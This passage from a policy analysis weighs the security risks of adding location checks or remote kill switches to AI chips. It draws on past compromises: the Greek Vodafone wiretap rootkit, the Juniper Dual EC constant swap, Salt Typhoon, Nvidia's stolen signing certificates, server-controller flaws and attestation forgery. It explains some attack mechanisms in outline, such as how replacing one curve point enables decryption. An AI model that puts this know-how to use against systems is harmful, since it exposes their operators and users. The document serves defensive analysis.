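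Vodafone discovered the operation by accident, after the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and broke the delivery of some text messages. Ericsson investigated, found the tapped numbers in saved copies of the exchange's memory, and warned Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone removed the software within days, which almost certainly alerted the intruders before police could trace the shadow phones. Later Vodafone wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for the relevant period. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, suspicion had fallen on insiders and on US intelligence, but nobody had proved who was responsible.

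Ericsson's code for copying calls was already available, so the intruders did not have to write their own, although people who could rewrite a running telephone exchange probably could have. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, both took the case as evidence that wiretap interfaces attract abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and good procedures, which Vodafone lacked.

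### Juniper: changing the lock on a possible backdoor

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which ran an operating system called ScreenOS. Companies and the US government used the devices to connect offices through encrypted virtual private networks. An attacker needed to change only a few constants in ScreenOS, because it already contained code that could work as a backdoor. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of old versions of the software.

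Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict. In 2008 Juniper began producing them with Dual EC, a generator designed by the NSA. Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. But someone who chooses Q can pick it so that they know a secret number d for which P = dQ.

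Suppose the generator's current secret state is s. Its output reveals most of the point sQ, and an attacker can guess the two missing bytes by trying 65,536 possibilities (by coincidence, the same number as for Clipper's checksum). The attacker then multiplies by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The generator uses sP to set its next state, so the attacker knows that state and can calculate every later number, including those that protect the encrypted connection. The output looks random to anyone without d.

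Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that this was possible. In 2013 the New York Times strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC with this weakness in mind. Juniper then assured customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used its own Q and passed the output through a second generator. But Juniper never showed how it had chosen Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone knew the matching d, and a programming error meant that the second generator never ran. The 2008 release had also lengthened a random value that the devices sent openly, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes.

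In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, a constant in the random number generator of its NetScreen devices. From then on, anyone who knew d, the secret number matching the new Q, could record a NetScreen connection and often decrypt it without touching the device. To confirm this, Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a Q of their own and decrypted connections to it in three configurations. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. By then it had been distributing the intruder's Q in official releases for more than three years.

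Checkoway and colleagues don't name a culprit. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* mentions suspicions of Chinese government backing, but it also wrongly says that another company, RSA, made the firewalls, so it is weak evidence.

The Juniper case is relevant to chip firmware because a signature check gives no protection if the attacker changes the code before the maker signs it. If a chip with an off-switch stored the authority's public key in its firmware, an intruder could replace that key much as Juniper's intruder replaced Q. Petrie's design hardwires the key, which would prevent this once the chip had left the factory.

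The Juniper case also weakens the argument that governance features such as an off-switch add little risk because a malicious firmware update can already disable any chip. Checkoway and colleagues point out that an attacker who has to build an access mechanism from scratch must usually make large changes, which a reviewer is more likely to notice. Taking over an existing mechanism may require changing only one number.

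### Salt Typhoon: what the hackers reached

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, investigators found that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into some of the systems that handle these wiretap requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the group's hacks affected at least nine US telecom companies over two years.

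The most careful official account is a joint statement issued in November 2024 by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It lists three things that the hackers obtained:

- customers' call records;
- the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics;
- copies of "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

The third item confirms that the hackers copied material connected with wiretaps or similar orders. It doesn't establish that they listened to police wiretaps or set up new ones, as the intruders in Greece did. The FBI (2025) used almost the same wording in its appeal for tips the following April. Some press accounts suggest that the hackers used the wiretap systems to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign, but the official statements list the stolen communications separately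 and don't explain how the hackers got them.

The wiretap data may have been valuable even without recordings. According to Fortune (2024), the stolen information suggested that the hackers might have been looking for surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers suspected agents of foreign powers. Beijing could use a list of those targets to learn which of its spies the FBI had found.

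Wiretap systems were one of Salt Typhoon's several targets, according to a senior FBI official in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers apparently got in by other routes. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* describes them entering through an old flaw in Cisco equipment or with stolen passwords, then moving on to other systems. Without the wiretap systems, Salt Typhoon would still have been in the networks, but it would have had less to steal.

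Later disclosures have mostly concerned the wider campaign. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory by the NSA, CISA, FBI and foreign partners, described hackers concentrating on the large routers at the core and edge of telecoms networks. CISA (2025) said they were trying to keep long-term access. The NSA linked the activity to three named Chinese companies that supply the country's Ministry of State Security and army.

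In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and data-centre space in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One carrier's network appeared in routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a study that CISA commissioned in 2022 and then withheld for four years. The study found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks, including one in SS7, an old system that the networks use to exchange instructions. Former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but not to break in. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing the study in 2022 would have given Congress time to set security standards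 and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right, because publishing the weaknesses might also have helped attackers.

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on an unclassified system that stored records of whom surveillance targets communicated with, but not what they said. An intruder had come in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese link, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

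### Does "no good backdoor" apply to chips?

Outsiders abused these access systems even though their existence had been disclosed. Congress required American wiretap systems by public law, and Ericsson had told Vodafone that its software included an interception function. Nvidia has said there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, but these cases suggest that announcing a chip's tracking feature won't make it safe either.

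The best objection to the comparison is that wiretap systems are built to hand over people's communications, so an intruder who takes one over can get those communications too. A location check that only reports where a chip is gives an intruder no such power, so a takeover like the one in Greece would do far less damage.

These cases also can't give a reliable failure rate. They exaggerate the risk because they are famous for going wrong, while many phone companies have run wiretap systems for decades without a known takeover. But other cases have probably gone undiscovered. Vodafone found its intruders only because they disrupted some text messages, and Juniper's went unnoticed for more than three years.

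These cases show that states will work hard to reach a privileged system, and that the records around it can be worth stealing on their own. The FBI breach is the closest parallel to a breach of a location database, because it exposed information about targets but not the content of their calls. A foreign state that broke into the Commerce Department's chip records might learn which shipments investigators suspected, and smugglers could then abandon those routes. Keeping the list of open investigations separate from the location data would take little effort and would reduce this danger.

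Long, unnoticed access to a kill switch would be even more useful to an attacker than the same access to a wiretap. A spy has to keep using a wiretap to learn anything, and each use may leave traces. A state that wanted to stop an enemy's AI chips at the start of a war could break into the command system, do nothing for two years and then send a single order. The enemy would notice the outage, but too late to prevent it.

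Checkoway and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a new access system should have to show that nobody could subvert it the way attackers subverted ScreenOS. That demand is sensible for a remote-disable function but probably too strict for a location check, since ordinary firmware updates could not meet it. It would be more practical to require the designers of a location check to show that someone who controlled the whole checking system still couldn't change how a chip runs or read what is on it.

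## Weaknesses already found in AI servers and Nvidia's signing keys

Tracking or remote-disable features would be added to servers that already accept updates and commands over a network. Researchers have found serious flaws in those channels, and criminals have stolen signing material from Nvidia. A location check that only reports would add little to these weaknesses. But the existing weaknesses are a poor argument for a kill switch, which would connect fleets that an attacker now has to break into separately.

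### The Lapsus$ theft

In February 2022 an extortion gang called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The gang claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*. The security company Sophos wrote that the stolen data apparently included card schematics, internal documents, and driver and firmware code. Halcyon's *LAPSUS$ attacks Nvidia* reports that it also included more than 70,000 employee email addresses, along with password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack.

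Lapsus$ threatened to leak Nvidia's hardware files unless the company released new firmware that removed the cryptocurrency-mining limiter from every 30-series card. Nvidia had announced the limiter a year earlier so that more of its GeForce gaming cards would go to gamers. It detected Ethereum mining and halved the card's mining speed. ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* reproduces a later ultimatum that Nvidia make all its drivers open source by 4 March or see its chip designs published.

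Like a governance feature, the mining limiter stopped people from using hardware they owned for a purpose the maker wanted to discourage. That gave Lapsus$ a cause that some of Nvidia's customers shared. The gang was trying to sell its own bypass at the same time, though PC Gamer couldn't confirm that the bypass existed (*Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*). If Nvidia had given in and removed the limiter, the bypass would have been worthless, so the limiter may have been partly a pretext. The gang had also reportedly broken into Samsung by early March.

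A geofence or licence on AI chips would have much richer opponents than the limit on gaming cards did, because smugglers already move billions of dollars' worth of chips a year. The Lapsus$ theft is fair evidence that usage limits attract thieves. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders would turn a limit against users, because Lapsus$ wanted the limit removed and threatened to leak Nvidia's secrets rather than attack its customers' cards. However, a thief looking for a way around a limit might also steal keys that a saboteur could use.

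Criminals found another use for some of what Lapsus$ took. The stolen files included code-signing certificates, which Nvidia used to show computers that a program came from the company. Venafi, which sells protection for such certificates, described malicious files that someone had signed with them and uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, to see whether those programs would accept them. *Hackers Now Signing Malware With Stolen NVIDIA Certificates* (Law, 2022) had reported the misuse by 8 March, about two weeks after the break-in.

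These certificates were for programs that run on ordinary computers. GPUs use different keys to check their firmware, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ got those. A company would normally keep its most valuable keys in a hardware security module. The theft therefore doesn't show that Nvidia would lose the keys to an off-switch, but intruders have taken signing material from Nvidia at least once, and people with no interest in mining were using it within days.

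### Flaws in management controllers

Management controllers let administrators control a server remotely. *A Historic First*, by the security company Eclypsium, describes a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that the US company AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. It let an attacker make the controller treat an outside request as if it came from the server itself, and so become an administrator without a password. The flaw scored 10.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

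On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added it to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Eclypsium says it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. CISA's notice did not name attackers or victims, so the scale of the attacks is unknown.

An intruder who used the flaw could install ransomware, rewrite the server's firmware or restart the machine endlessly. They could also raise the voltage until it permanently damaged the hardware, which is more harm than most proposed kill switches would do. Eclypsium warns that someone who took over one controller could spread to others on the same management network and put thousands of servers into restart loops that staff could only stop in person. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the worst case.

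Nvidia's own security researchers report in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* that they found 18 flaws in AMI's controller firmware and built working attacks for nine. One flaw, publicly known since 2013, leaked scrambled passwords. Another let an attacker run code before logging in, and the firmware lacked protections that are standard in modern software. The team took over the server's main operating system from the controller and confirmed that an attacker could switch off Secure Boot. AMI patched the flaws after Nvidia reported them.

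Nvidia writes that the remote powers of management controllers expand "the attack surface", which is close to its objection to kill switches. But it still uses the controllers in its DGX H100 servers, and recommends isolating them, patching them and watching their logs. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because the operator benefits from a management controller every day and can keep it on a private network. An off-switch would do little for the operator, and someone outside the operator's company would have to be able to reach it.

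A controller's firmware should be hard to replace, because the controller checks a signature before it accepts an update, but on some Supermicro servers that check was faulty. Supermicro patched the first flaw in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), from the security company Binarly, reported a way around the patch and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro patched both, and Binarly got around those patches too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) confirmed that the January 2026 versions worked, after three rounds of fixes over more than a year. In each case, an altered file could pass the check with a genuine signature, because the signature no longer covered all the code that the controller would run.

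Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates the two flaws from September 2025 at 7.2, partly because the attacker first needs high-level access to the controller. An outsider would have to gain that access through another flaw or trick an administrator into installing the malicious firmware file. A successful attacker could then install code that survives restarts and can reach the main operating system, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Ivanov also found that Supermicro was still signing its firmware with the same key. Nobody had reported that key stolen, and other checks now block the old firmware versions, but a new key would have added a second safeguard against reinstalling them.

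A signed stop command or a licence would depend on the same kind of check. Supermicro needed three attempts to fix the faulty check, even though a specialist company had told it exactly what was wrong. It could keep trying only because the check was in software rather than silicon.

### Flaws in Nvidia's own products

Nvidia's eight-GPU boards have a management controller separate from the server's main one. In March 2025, an alert from the UAE's Cyber Security Council, posted by the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM, warned of a flaw in this controller. An intruder with administrator access to the main controller could gain the same access on the GPU board. Someone who broke in through a flaw like MegaRAC's could therefore have gone on to reach the GPUs. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* reports that the same kind of problem later appeared in Nvidia's newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, and gives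 it a lower severity score of 6.7.

The alert also covered a GPU firmware flaw that could let a cloud customer with ordinary access to a rented GPU cause an outage. The table lists these flaws alongside those in the main controllers.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker could gain | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC login | A network connection to the controller | Full control of the server, including the power to damage it | 10.0 |
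| Supermicro update check | Administrator access to the controller | Altered firmware that survives restarts | 7.2 |
| Nvidia board controller (Hopper) | Administrator access to the main controller | Control of the GPU board's controller | 8.1 |
| Nvidia GPU firmware (Hopper) | A customer's access to the GPU | An outage | 6.8 |

Most of these flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has some access, so a careful operator can stop an attack at several points. The MegaRAC flaw was so serious because an attacker needed only a network connection to the controllers, which should not be available if the operator has isolated them properly.

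Nvidia's drivers and tools have also had serious flaws. The worst of a batch fixed in May 2026, which ADGM located in the Linux driver, had a severity score of 8.8 and could let an attacker run code, steal data or crash the system, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists a July 2026 patch for DCGM Exporter, a program that passes GPU readings to monitoring systems. DCGM Exporter does a job much like the Fleet Intelligence agent's, and the patch shows that software meant only to report can still have security holes.

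A known flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. When heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* covered another batch, affecting the DGX and HGX platforms among others, there were no reports of attacks. Published flaws also show that someone is looking for them, which may not be true of a vendor that announces none.

Some attacks don't depend on a mistake in the code. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed GPUThor, which corrupts a GPU's memory by accessing neighbouring rows of it very rapidly. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the researchers caused errors on all four workstation cards they tested and gained full control of a computer through one of them. The attacker only needs to be able to run an ordinary program on the GPU. Nvidia had recommended turning on error correction to defend against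 an earlier version of the attack. With error correction on, an RTX A6000 still had an uncorrectable error about every two hours, and each one stopped all work on the card until someone reset it.

These were older workstation cards, and the H100 and its successors use a different type of memory, so the result may not carry over to large AI data centres. On the cards where the attack works, a customer sharing a GPU could already shut down another customer's job, even if the chip had no governance features.

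### TEE.fail and borrowed attestation

Attestation is supposed to let customers trust a server they don't own. In confidential computing, the processor keeps a customer's data in an encrypted area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the server's administrator shouldn't be able to read. Before sending data, the customer asks for an attestation, which is signed proof that this protection is on.

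In October 2025 a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how someone with physical access to a server could forge that proof (summarised in Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors encrypted the same data in the same memory location identically every time, and the team used the repeated patterns to work out secret keys. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but this team built one from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

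Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and the attacker can take it away afterwards. The team extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

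The effect on Nvidia was less direct. The team could present a genuine proof from a GPU in another computer as their own, without extracting a GPU's private key or breaking its signature. This worked because Nvidia's proof did not identify the virtual machine the GPU was protecting. A customer might then believe that an H100 was protecting a private conversation with an AI model when the model was running with no protection. Whoever runs the server would be best placed to do this.

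Borrowed proofs are less of a problem for a location check that times the GPU's own signed reply, because relaying the reply adds delay and makes the chip look further away. A system that timed the server and checked the GPU's identity separately would be easier to fool, because a server in Singapore could reply quickly while a GPU in Shenzhen supplied the proof. Fleet Intelligence could use either design. Borrowed proofs would mainly help smugglers and would give an outsider no power over somebody else's chips.

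None of the three chipmakers offered a full fix. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. Nvidia told Goodin that adding physical controls to protections such as Intel's would reduce the risk to its GPUs.

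Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is the threat these systems are supposed to address. Goodin found that Nvidia had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". The makers have a better case on the engineering, because encrypting the same data differently each time would slow a server that has to protect terabytes of memory. Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

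The equipment has become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts that an intruder could install in minutes. After that, the attack runs entirely in software, and on Intel's system it can forge attestation. A remote ransomware gang could not install the device without help, but a bribed technician or someone who handles the server before delivery could. Exported AI servers often pass through a distributor and a reseller, which gives a foreign intelligence service more chances to tamper with them.

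The attack has also made some users want location checks. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin. A customer therefore can't tell whether it is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have since begun checking that their protected servers are in trusted locations. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential machine is running in a known data centre.

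Attested connections can also lead a customer to verify one server and then send data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation proof to the connection, and none prevented this. The protocol checks a server's software but not where the server is.

Location verification can therefore protect a chip's users as well as police them, but the checks proposed for export control would provide only some of that protection. Timing checks can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a nearby warehouse, and the result would go to a regulator or Nvidia, so the person renting the GPU might never see it.

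### How much would a governance feature add?

One reading of these weaknesses is that governance features add very little risk. An intruder who controls the management controllers or Nvidia's firmware updates can already disable chips, so a program that only requests a signature from the GPU is a minor addition.

This is mostly right for a location check that can only report. Its location records and failed checks create new risks, but neither would let an intruder stop the chips. An operator who wants to avoid an outage should put far more effort into isolating and patching management controllers than into resisting a location check based on a timed ping.

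The reading is much less convincing for remote disable, because it leaves out how many chips one break-in would affect. Suppose 100 cloud companies have equally large fleets, and each has a 5% chance per year of a break-in that stops all its chips. On average, 5% of the chips would stop each year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that 20 or more companies would lose their fleets in the same year is about one in ten million.

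Now add a shared off-switch that is ten times better protected, with a 0.5% annual chance that an attacker takes it over and stops everything. The average share of chips stopped each year is

1 − (0.95 × 0.995) ≈ 5.5%

which is barely higher than before. But there is now a one-in-200 chance each year of losing all 100 fleets. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the switch added little, and would miss almost all of the danger.

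The percentages are invented, and assuming independence makes the present system look safer than it is. The MegaRAC flaw exposed controllers from many server makers at once, so a large simultaneous attack is already more likely than one in ten million. Still, an attacker using the flaw had to find and reach each company's controllers, and companies that kept theirs on isolated networks were much safer. Companies couldn't isolate their chips from a remote-disable switch in the same way, because an outside authority must be able to use it.

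Nvidia's update system is the best counterexample, because it is already a central target. But operators can test an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere, and they would have no such chance if chips had to obey a stop command at once. The delays and multiple signatures proposed for off-switches would help, but the authority's keys would still need guarding in addition to Nvidia's.

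Existing weaknesses can also make a new feature more dangerous. If licences lapse when chips restart, for example, an intruder who controls a server's management controller could make them lapse by restarting the chips. A regulator that wanted licensed chips would therefore have to worry about the security of every management controller in the fleet, including those from suppliers that needed three attempts to fix a signature check.
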